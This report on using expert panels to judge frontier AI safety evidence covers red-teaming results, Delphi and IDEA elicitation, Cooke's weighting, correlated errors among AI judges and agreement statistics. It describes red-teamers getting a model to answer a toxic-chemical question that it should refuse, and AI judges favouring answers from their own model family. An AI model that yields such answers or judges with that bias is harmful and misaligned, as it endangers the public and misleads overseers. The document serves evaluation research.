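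Google DeepMind's later exercise used a more careful procedure. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) collected 8,360 conversations from 225 red-teamers and had two people rate each one and explain their rating in writing. If the two ratings differed by at least two points on a four-point scale, a third person read the explanations and gave another judgement. Agreement was still only about 0.50. Some raters had read the instructions differently, for instance on whether a fictional story containing a harmful stereotype broke the rules.

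For hate speech and stereotypes, the choice of raters in the exercise also made a clearer difference than the choice of attackers. Raters from the group that a conversation targeted found a violation in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for other raters in the results table (30% in the text). Attackers from the targeted group were not significantly more successful than other attackers.

Professionally trained raters still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute training session. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings, roughly the share of their variation that reflected real differences between responses, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56,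 which is still low for decisions about safety. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and psychosis than about attention deficit disorder.

Their disagreement was partly about values. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the AI was not a professional, and so gave 92% of the responses 2 out of 5 for how well the AI explained its limits. A colleague thought that recommending professional help was enough. When the colleague gave a response 4, the stricter psychiatrist nearly always gave it 2. The average is 3, a score neither of them gave. With only three raters, the study cannot show how common such splits are, but it shows that averaging can hide a disagreement readers would want to know about.

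Clinicians in other studies have disagreed just as sharply. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians disagreed on 229 ratings of chatbot behaviour. The most common split, accounting for 27.5% of these disagreements, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same item, slightly below the 0.49 between a clinician and an AI judge.

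Raters seem better at ranking harms than at measuring them. The four raters in *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, ranked categories of prompts by harmfulness in almost the same order, although their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Pairs of raters disagreed on 27% of individual responses when labeling them harmful or safe. A panel may therefore find it easier to decide which of two failures is worse than whether either crosses a threshold.

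Panel members are likely to disagree most about borderline cases. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts, and the ratings differed most for prompts in the middle-to-high range of harm. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation, while raters' personal traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. Recruiting a varied panel is worthwhile, but the choice of cases is likely to affect agreement more than the choice of members.

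Automated scoring is consistent, but its results depend on the choice of scoring tool. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models. The measured attack success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated the older model as more vulnerable and another the newer one, although a human rater saw little difference. All eight agreed on 928 responses, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human rater considered successful attacks. One researcher supplied all the human labels, so they are only a reference point.

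Wan and colleagues trace part of the problem to evaluators confusing whether the model did what the user asked with whether its answer could cause harm. Of the 76 research papers they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. A panel can avoid this confusion by answering the two questions separately.

Most of this evidence concerns offensive speech and mental health, where values matter a great deal. Experts may agree more often on technical questions, such as whether a piece of malicious code runs, but they may still disagree on how much that code matters. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point to substantial disagreement among biosecurity experts about how much risk AI adds.

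### The two methods compared

A panel judges cases, each of which is a single item such as a test record or a safety claim. Every member receives the same evidence pack, a fixed set of documents and results. The table compares this arrangement with red-teaming by individuals. The comparison is based partly on reasoning about how the methods work, and a pilot would have to compare them directly.

| | Red-teaming by individuals | Judgement by a panel |
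|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Access to the system, instructions and a time limit | The same evidence pack and questions for every member |
| Incentives | To find failures, or to complete many attempts | To reach a judgement that members can defend |
| Output | Examples of failures, sometimes with a success rate | A graded judgement with reasons and any dissent |
| Comparability between models | Poor unless the testers, instructions, number of tries and scoring match | Better if the panel, questions and type of evidence stay the same |
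| Cost | Rises with the number of attempts and the skill they need | Rises with the number of cases and members |
| Typical failure | Missing a flaw, or reporting one that hardly matters | Agreeing on a wrong answer, or overlooking missing evidence |

Paying evaluators per task can lead them to rush. Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers per set of five conversations, and some reused a template to produce insults quickly. Panel members paid per case would have a similar reason to skim the evidence.

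The costs are hard to compare because red-teamers produce attempts and panels produce judgements. At Anthropic's main rate of $7.50 to $9.50 per set, all 38,961 attempts would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in pay. If five panel members each spent two days on a case at an assumed $1,000 a day, the same money would pay for about six or seven judgements. Expert red-teaming is much more expensive than crowdwork, and AISI found that it covers fewer subjects than automated tests.

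Structured instructions can make red-teaming exercises easier to compare. Weidinger and colleagues generated instructions for testers by randomly combining settings such as the rule to break and the group to target, which spread the attempts fairly evenly over the intended subjects. Another exercise could use the same settings, but a change in the testers' skill could still look like a change in the model.

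The larger weakness of red-teaming is that it often stops too early. Vaccaro and colleagues object that exercises usually end once harmful content appears. Testers rarely examine the questions a panel would ask, which are whether someone could use the content and whether a person with a search engine could have done as well without the model.

A panel is weakest at finding unknown problems. Its members read the results of tests that others chose, so a flaw that nobody looked for will not appear in the evidence pack. A panel that read all 38,961 of Anthropic's red-teaming records would have learned almost nothing about malicious code. A good member might notice the gap and ask for more tests, but ten people would find more flaws by trying to break the system than by reading the same documents. A panel should therefore never replace red-teaming, and when it reaches a favourable judgement, it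 should list what the testers did not try.

### Following one flaw from discovery to judgement

In a combined process, red-teamers supply examples, other testers turn them into measurements, and the panel judges what the measurements mean. For example, a red-teamer might get a model to answer a question about a toxic chemical that it should have refused. She would save the full record, the model version, her instructions and the number of earlier failed attempts.

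A second tester then repeats the request 40 times and gets a harmful answer 12 times, so the failure is real and fairly frequent. This step keeps false reports away from the panel, whose time is expensive. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the curl software project closed its reward scheme for security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. If a panel had to judge every report and the same share were confirmed, more than 95% of its cases would be flaws that nobody could confirm.

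The testers next measure how widely the safeguard fails. They draw 100 requests at random from a larger set written in advance, and a chemist marks nine of the answers as harmful. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of harmful answers across the larger set is roughly 5% to 16%. The chemist also checks how much of the information a competent person could find without the model. The developer replies that its monitoring would detect and block anyone who made such requests, and the organisers add the reply to the evidence pack.

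Five panel members now judge the case and agree that the model should have refused. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, three rate the case 4, one rates it 3, and one rates it 2 because the answers leave out the hardest step. The median is 4. They rate the developer's monitoring as unproven because the evidence pack has no figures on how many such users the monitoring catches. The panel reports a serious weakness, with one dissent on severity, and asks for a test of the monitoring.

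A panel has to fix its questions and the meaning of each grade before the first case arrives. In August 2024, the organisers of a public exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference invited participants to report flaws in OLMo, an open model. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), a "vendor panel" ruled on the reports and had to adjust its criteria and procedures during the event as technical, legal and ethical problems came up. Such changes are reasonable in a first trial, but they mean two similar reports could receive different rulings depending on when they arrived.

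After the developer repairs the safeguard, the red-teamers try to break it again, and the testers draw a fresh random sample of 100 requests. If none of them produces a harmful answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. The panel would then have to decide whether 3% is acceptable for a harm it had graded 4 out of 5.

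## How should a panel reach its judgement?

Groups usually reach a judgement by talking until most people agree. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, described three weaknesses of this approach, drawing on research at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere. The person who talks most sways the group, although talkativeness has little to do with knowledge. Much of the talk serves the speakers' own interests, and people give way to the majority. More often than not, groups that had talked were less accurate than the median of individual estimates made without discussion.

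The better procedures therefore have members judge in private and combine their judgements by a fixed rule. They differ in how much discussion they allow and in whether they give every member's judgement equal weight.

### Delphi and IDEA

RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes it as a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. Panel members answer anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters), and asks them to answer again. After the last round, a statistic such as the median becomes the group's answer, so members don't have to agree.

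The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a discussion. It grew out of Australian government requests for better decisions on biosecurity, and its developers later tested it in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the steps. Members investigate a question and answer it privately, see how their answers compare, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and privately answer again. The organisers then combine the second answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous words and share evidence, and members do not have to reach consensus.

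### One case from question to verdict

In the earlier example of the chemical weapon safeguards, the developer counted two successes in 300 attempts, and the standard allows one in a hundred. An IDEA-style panel of five could handle the case as follows.

The organisers first fix a precise question, such as: "If untrained people made 1,000 determined attempts against this version of the model and its safeguards, how many would produce usable help?" They also define "usable help" and state the limit, which is 10. Doing this before the evidence arrives stops anyone from moving the standard to fit the result. Hemming and Burgman's guide advises organisers to specify details such as time, method and units, and to ask for frequencies where possible. "Does the model meet the standard?" is a worse question because members could take it to ask either whether the model probably meets the standard or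 whether the evidence shows this with 95% confidence. These readings can lead to different answers. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, two successes in 300 attempts leave about a 42% chance that the true rate is above 1%, so the model probably meets the standard, but the evidence falls far short of showing this with 95% confidence.

Every member then receives the same evidence pack, so nobody relies on a private briefing from the developer. But the pack can cause anchoring, in which people's estimates stay close to a number they have already seen, even an irrelevant one. Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend holding back background information until after the first round. The panel needs the evidence from the start, but the organisers can hold back other people's conclusions. They could send out the records of all 300 attempts without the developer's marks, and reveal the developer's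 count and other evaluators' opinions later.

Members next give their first ratings in private, with written reasons. In IDEA's format for quantities, each member gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies within the range. Giving the extremes first makes people consider why they might be wrong before they settle on a best guess.

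Private ratings also prevent cascades, in which members defer to those who spoke before them. Suppose members speak in turn and the first two call the safeguards adequate. The third has doubts but assumes the others noticed something she missed, so she agrees. The fourth then hears three people agree, although only two have given their own view. If the remaining members also defer, the panel can reach a unanimous judgement based on only two members' opinions.

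The organisers circulate the ratings and reasons without names, which makes it harder for members to defer to the most senior person. In a panel of five, members will still guess who wrote a specialist comment, such as one about chemical yields. The organisers can at least keep names off the ratings, and the facilitator can ask senior members to speak last.

Discussion guards against a different error, in which one member's knowledge never reaches the others. In this case, the chemist has found ten harmful answers that the developer marked as harmless. Nobody else on the panel has the training to recognise that they are harmful, and a median of the first ratings would hide the chemist's finding. The facilitator should therefore ask the members with the highest and lowest estimates to explain them, and check whether the others have understood.

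Members then rate the case again in private, so they can change their minds without embarrassment or keep an unpopular view without having to defend it. The organisers publish in advance the rule for combining these final ratings, so the chair cannot choose a summary that suits a preferred verdict. The report also includes dissenting members' reasons. If the chemist later proves right, readers can see that the panel had the information but gave it too little weight.

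For this procedure, Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months to prepare the questions and two to six weeks to put up to 20 or 30 of them to one group. A panel that reuses its questions could save much of the preparation time.

### Does the procedure improve accuracy?

RAND's 1968 experiments collected about 13,000 answers, mostly from students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The questions had numerical answers that the students could only estimate, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Dalkey found that anonymous feedback improved the group's median estimate more often than it worsened it, although the average improvement was small.

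The results for discussion were less clear. In one experiment, two groups of five answered 20 questions, half by questionnaire and half by discussion, trying to reach agreement. The questionnaire answers were closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answers on seven, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. The median improved on eight questions and got worse on four. They then talked in groups of two or three and gave new individual estimates, which improved the median on nine questions and worsened it on eight. Discussion may therefore do less harm when members don't have to agree.

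These students had little private knowledge to share, while a chemist and a statistician on a safety panel have a lot. More recent evidence favours a discussion round. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test on natural resource questions in which pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones, and feedback and discussion improved the pooled judgements further. The protocol's developers took part in that study.

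A group can also converge without becoming more accurate. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) found that the spread of opinions usually narrowed from round to round. In the experiments published the next year, how far people moved depended partly on their distance from the true answer and partly on their distance from the group's median, so some of the movement was conformity. A panel should therefore publish both sets of ratings, so that readers can see whether members moved because of an argument or only towards the middle.

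RAND also published the harshest criticism of Delphi, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman judged the method against the standards of experimental design and questionnaire research, concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted it replaced with more rigorous questionnaires. A panel can answer part of this criticism by regularly judging seeded cases, whose right answers the organisers know and the members do not. Forecasters who use Delphi to predict distant events often can't check their judgement this way.

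### Mean, median or majority?

Suppose the five members' final best guesses for the chemical weapons question are 5, 7, 7, 9 and 40 successes per 1,000 attempts. The chemist guessed 40 because she counts 12 harmful answers in 300 instead of two. The members also estimate the probability that the true number exceeds the limit of 10, at 10%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 95%.

| Rule | Result | Does the model meet the limit of 10? |
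|---|---|---|
| Mean of the best guesses | 13.6 | No |
| Median of the best guesses | 7 | Yes |
| Majority vote | 4 to 1 | Yes |
| Mean probability of exceeding the limit | 38% | Probably, with a large chance that it does not |

The mean reflects the chemist's estimate, but one careless or dishonest member can distort it. If she had written 500, the mean would have been 105.6 and the median still 7. The drawback of the median is that it would be 7 whether the chemist had found ten mislabelled answers or a thousand.

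In a panel with an odd number of members, a majority vote and the median of the members' estimates always fall on the same side of a limit. The vote discards more information, because a 4 to 1 result looks the same whether the four members are nearly certain or barely persuaded.

Umpires in professional wargames face a similar problem when they decide whether a player's move succeeds. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes one established practice. Participants estimate the odds independently and reveal their estimates at the same time. In groups of fewer than about 20, the median estimate is used, and the organisers record the spread because disagreement is informative. However, when Epstein tried this with a panel of four AI judges, the spread did not show which rulings were fragile. Dalkey likewise found only a weak correlation (0.26) between the spread of answers to a question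 and the group's error, although questions with more spread had larger errors on average.

The average probability is often the most useful figure for safety decisions. Someone who would tolerate at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit can see that 38% is too high, but could not tell this from the median or the vote. A panel could report the average probability alongside the median and the individual ratings.

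Organisers should not average the ends of members' ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's own range and which both consider very unlikely. Averaging the experts' probabilities instead spreads the panel's belief over both ranges.

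The way a panel combines its members' estimates can greatly affect the result. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled probability distributions was close to 200. Across 570 predictions from 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians produced errors about 1.46 times as large as those from pooling their distributions with equal weights. Asking members for ranges is therefore worthwhile even if readers want only a single number.

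### Cooke's classical model

Some members will be better judges than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model to measure these differences and weight experts accordingly. Experts answer the questions of interest and a set of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert usually gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

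The calibration score measures whether the expert's probabilities are right. Williams (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, explains the idea with an expert who gives 25% ranges. Such an expert is well calibrated if the truth falls inside them 25% of the time. In Cooke's format, the three values create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas. If *s<sub>k</sub>* is the share of true answers that actually fall in bin *k* and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the expected share, the mismatch is

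*I* = Σ *s<sub>k</sub>* ln(*s<sub>k</sub>* / *p<sub>k</sub>*)

With *N* seed questions, the calibration score *C* is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*NI*. Roughly, this is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. A score near 1 is excellent, while a conventional statistical test would reject the expert's probabilities at a score below 0.05.

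Experts get a higher information score for giving narrower ranges. For each question, the organisers take an interval that covers every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. An expert's score for the question is Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* ln(*p<sub>k</sub>* / *r<sub>k</sub>*), where *r<sub>k</sub>* is the fraction of this interval that the expert's bin *k* occupies. The expert's information score is the average over all the seed questions. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the interval scores 0, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 on an interval from 0 to 100 scores about 1.15.

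An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. The table shows three imaginary experts before any cut-off is applied. Each answered 20 seed questions, and their misses were split evenly between too high and too low.

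| Expert | True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 39% |
| B | 4 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 60% |
| C | 8 | 0.006 | 1.8 | 0.011 | 1% |

Expert C gives the most precise answers but gets almost no weight, because the true values too often fell outside C's ranges. Expert B gets more weight than the perfectly calibrated expert A, because B is more informative and only slightly overconfident.

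### Does performance weighting beat equal weighting?

Early tests favoured Cooke's model, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) identifies two flaws in them. The testers measured success with the same formula that sets the model's weights, and on the same seed questions used to set them.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested whether performance weighting still beats equal weighting on questions that were not used to set the weights. It took 33 studies with panels of 4 to 21 experts, set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions, and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting won in 32 of the 33 studies on the questions used to set the weights, and in 26 on new questions. The result on new questions would have a probability of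 about 0.001 if the methods were equally good. Earlier tests on new questions had mixed results. In one, performance weighting won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 42 of them. The gain came from narrower ranges. Calibration on new questions was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. About three quarters of the individual experts had calibration scores below 0.05, so a professional reputation is poor evidence that someone's stated probabilities are reliable.

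The researchers tested whether these differences were due to luck by randomly reshuffling the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times. If all experts in a panel were equally good, shuffling should make no difference. In 42 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration was above the median of the shuffled versions. The researchers estimate that differences between experts might be noise in about a fifth of panels.

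Cooke helped run both tests, and they still use the model's own score to measure success. However, a separate analysis of older studies used an independent measure and reached a similar result. According to Colson and Cooke, it found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of predictions on new questions. The case for performance weighting is fairly strong where good seed questions exist.

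Suitable seed questions, which test experts against known answers, may not exist for frontier AI. Organisers could ask members to predict the results of tests they haven't seen, such as how many of 200 attacks on a safeguard succeeded, but nobody knows the right answer to most questions about catastrophic risk. Twenty questions about the same model would also overlap. Calleo found that 18 to 21 related seed questions in three social science studies carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Good experts can also score badly when one surprise affects many answers. In simulations with related questions, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%.

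A new panel should therefore weight its members' judgements equally at first, but still score members on seeded cases. The organisers could use the scores to identify overconfident members, and could introduce unequal weights once the scores covered enough varied cases to be reliable. Even then, the weights should apply only to factual questions, because a member who predicts attack rates well has no special authority on how much risk the public should accept.

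### Nine AI judges, two votes

An extra panel member helps only if it makes different mistakes from the others. This matters when organisers consider adding AI models, which are cheap, can read thousands of test records, and take seconds to add.

The effective number of votes measures this. Suppose *n* judges make errors of the same typical size, and *r* is the average correlation between any two judges' errors. If each judge's errors have variance σ², the average of their judgements has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Independent judges would achieve the same variance with a panel of size

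*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Every judge counts in full when *r* is 0, and the whole panel counts as one judge when *r* is 1. With nine judges and *r* = 0.44, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99, or about two votes. The total cannot exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.3 here, however many judges join.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven developers. In the main tests, the models classified short passages, for example by whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their majority vote with that of 100 people. Each test used 1,000 items. On three such tests, the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. On a fourth, the models picked the better of two AI answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.44, and they were worth 1.99 votes.

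The best single model matched or beat the full panel every time. On one test the panel scored 72.0% and the best model 71.8%; on another the panel scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%. If the judges on the first test had erred independently, their majority vote would have scored about 94%. An organiser would need cases with known answers to identify the best model, so a panel still offers some protection against picking a bad one.

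Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seemed. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and about 9% of those verdicts were wrong. Weighting the models by accuracy, or using a more complicated method to infer their reliability, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Choosing models from different companies did not help much either, since the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

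These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tasks were much simpler than a safety case, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. But *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026), a medical review of AI judges, describes a similar pattern in an evaluation of a system that supports decisions about children's care. Panels of models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single model did, and the models agreed with one another more than with the physicians. When asked for a simple pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

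AI judges may also favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge pairs of answers from all four families, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No model judged its own answers. To separate favouritism from answer quality, the researchers compared how much support the same family's answers received from different judges. Every family's answers received more support from its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because judges could predict their own family's text more easily. The judges also chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

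A model from the developer under review should not help decide the verdict, and a panel without it could still make errors that all the models share. Tighter instructions would make AI judges more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. In Epstein's wargame, running the same judge twice changed 14% to 16% of outcomes when it set the odds freely, and 3% to 6% when it adjusted a figure from a rulebook.

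The safest arrangement is to treat AI judgements as evidence and let only people vote. Models could sort records, check calculations and look for gaps in the evidence pack, while a person reviews a random sample of the cases the models passed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that reports on AI panels state each judge's exact version, instructions and model family, and how often the judges make the same errors. Panel members should give their first ratings before seeing the models' opinions. In a mammography study that the review cites, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

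### Do human panels have the same problem?

Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. This looks much better than the AI result, but it doesn't show how a panel of experts would do. The estimate draws ten answers at random for each item from a pool of 100 people, rather than following the same ten people across items, so it cannot detect a blind spot that the members of a particular group share. Kohli also treated the majority view of the 100 people as the truth, so an error they all made would count as correct.

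Older evidence suggests that people from similar backgrounds tend to make similar errors. Dalkey compared the errors of student groups with those that chance alone would produce if individual guesses were scattered around the truth. The actual errors were clearly larger, so the students shared a bias that averaging could not remove. However, Cooke and colleagues note that an analysis of older expert panels found very few experts with strongly correlated errors. Those panels came from many fields, and their members were asked questions that had definite answers.

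Frontier AI evaluators come from a small field with close ties to the companies, so they could easily share assumptions about which dangers matter and what counts as good evidence. Brundage and colleagues found that safeguards and company practices were relatively neglected, which fits this concern, although limited access may also explain it. Nobody appears to have measured how correlated these evaluators' errors are.

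A standing body could measure how often its members make the same mistakes by comparing their answers on seeded cases. Kohli's estimates stabilised after about 200 items, and a human panel might take years to judge that many. Until then, a unanimous verdict from people with similar careers should count as fewer independent opinions than there are signatures. Agreement from a second panel would not show that the verdict is right, because two panels drawn from the same circle could both be wrong.

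### Who should sit on the panel?

A panel can gain more from varied members than from extra ones. If members' errors have a correlation of 0.2, five members are worth 2.8 independent votes, nine are worth 3.5, and a panel of any size is worth less than five. If organisers recruit more widely and reduce the correlation to 0.1, five members are worth 3.6 votes, slightly more than the nine-member panel. These correlations are illustrative, but the same trade-off applies whenever members' errors are correlated.

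In Dalkey's data, accuracy kept improving up to groups of 29, the largest he tried, but his groups only had to fill in questionnaires. A safety panel has to read a long evidence pack and hold a useful discussion, and every additional member costs money. Five to nine members is a sensible starting range, and an odd number avoids tied votes.

Expertise matters, but credentials are an imperfect guide to it. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical institute were better calibrated and more informative than their students on technical questions. However, Hemming and colleagues cite conservation research in which organisers could not tell in advance which experts would be reliable.

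For the chemical weapons case, the panel needs a chemist, a statistician and someone who knows how people attack AI safeguards. The other two members could come from outside AI, such as an accident investigator and an engineer who reviews safety claims for nuclear plants. They would know less about the model but might question assumptions that the AI specialists share. A standing body could keep a larger pool of specialists and choose from it to suit each case, subject to the conflict-of-interest rules discussed later.

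Whether people affected by a system should have a vote depends on what the panel is judging. A patient may understand much better than an engineer how a chatbot's cold reply feels to someone in crisis, but has no special knowledge of how many attacks on the chatbot will succeed. Raters from targeted groups also found somewhat more violations in Google DeepMind's red-teaming exercise. Affected people should therefore have a vote when the panel rates the severity of harms they may understand better, or decides what risk is acceptable. They should also help to write the standard.

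One affected member on a panel of five can't represent everyone affected, and taking the median could leave that member's view out of the result entirely. If affected members rate a harm differently from the specialists, the panel should report the two sets of ratings separately. Chemical weapons could harm almost anyone, so there is no obvious group to invite, and a public body would be better placed than any panel to decide how much risk from them is acceptable.

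## Would a second panel reach the same judgement?

A panel can follow a careful procedure and still reach a verdict that depends on who sat on it. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving the same frontier AI case to several panels. The closest evidence comes from scientific peer review, where organisers have given the same papers or grant applications to separate panels. The panels usually agreed more often than chance, but not often enough to make one panel's decision reliable in a close case.

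### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

A judgement is repeatable if the same panel would reach it again from the same evidence, reproducible if a different panel would reach it, and valid if it is true. None of these properties guarantees the others. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer of US medical grants was consistent in how they turned an application's weaknesses into a score, but that reviewers differed from one another. Such scores may be repeatable, but they are not reproducible.

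Panels can also agree on a wrong answer. In the chemical weapons example, four of five members passed the safeguards despite the chemist's objection. A second panel with no chemist might pass them unanimously. If the chemist was right, both panels would be wrong. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives a simpler example. Two committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would make consistent decisions, but not correct ones.

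AI testers use some of these words differently. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and test conditions. It calls a result internally valid if it is true within the test setting, and externally valid if it also holds outside that setting. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate all three properties. But a test can be reproducible in this sense even if two panels disagree about what its result means.

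A panel's repeatability is hard to measure because its members remember cases. Organisers can wait several months, change the names and other surface details, and present the case again among new ones. If a panel often contradicts itself, there is little point in asking whether another panel agrees with it.

### How to measure agreement

The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which two panels agree, but it can be very misleading. Suppose two panels judge the same 100 safety claims with these results:

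| | Second panel passes | Second panel fails |
|---|---|---|
| First panel passes | 70 | 10 |
| First panel fails | 10 | 10 |

Each panel passes 80 of the 100 claims, and the two reach the same verdict on 80. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the second panel passed half of the 20 claims that the first panel failed. Two panels that each passed 80% of claims at random would, on average, both pass 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%.

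Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With observed agreement of 0.80 and chance agreement of 0.68, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Raw agreement becomes more misleading when failures are rare. If each panel fails five of 100 claims but never the same one, they agree on 90% of claims, yet kappa is −0.05.

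Researchers often label these values. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* uses a common set of labels, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These labels are only conventions, and a "fair" kappa of 0.375 would be alarming if it meant that a developer whose safeguards failed could ask for a second panel and have an even chance of passing.

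Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two raters, missing ratings and numerical scales. It equals 1 − *D<sub>o</sub>*/*D<sub>e</sub>*, where *D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement expected by chance. On a numerical scale, disagreement is usually the squared difference between ratings, so a near miss counts for much less than a large gap. For example, if one panel rates the severity of four flaws as 1, 2, 4 and 5, and another rates them 2, 2, 4 and 4, alpha is 0.88. If the analyst counts only exact matches as agreement, alpha falls to 0.36. Krippendorff considers values above 0.80 reliable and values from 0.67 to 0.80 good enough for tentative conclusions.

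The intraclass correlation is the usual measure for continuous ratings, according to Giraudeau, Leyrat and colleagues (2011), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between cases:

ICC = σ²<sub>cases</sub> / (σ²<sub>cases</sub> + σ²<sub>error</sub>)

Some versions of the agreement statistic ignore whether one panel is harsher than another overall. If one panel always rates severity one point higher than another, a "consistency" version gives a perfect score, while an "absolute agreement" version counts the gap as error. A body that decides whether systems cross a fixed threshold needs the absolute agreement version, because one point can change the verdict.

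All these coefficients depend on the choice of cases. If real differences between cases have a variance of 4 and errors have a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation is 0.8. If the organisers select only borderline cases, whose real differences have a variance of 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.2, even though the raters are just as accurate. A standing body should therefore publish the spread of its cases alongside any agreement figure.

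### Two committees, the same papers

As programme chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.33. Each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers, and the other committee rejected about half of those.

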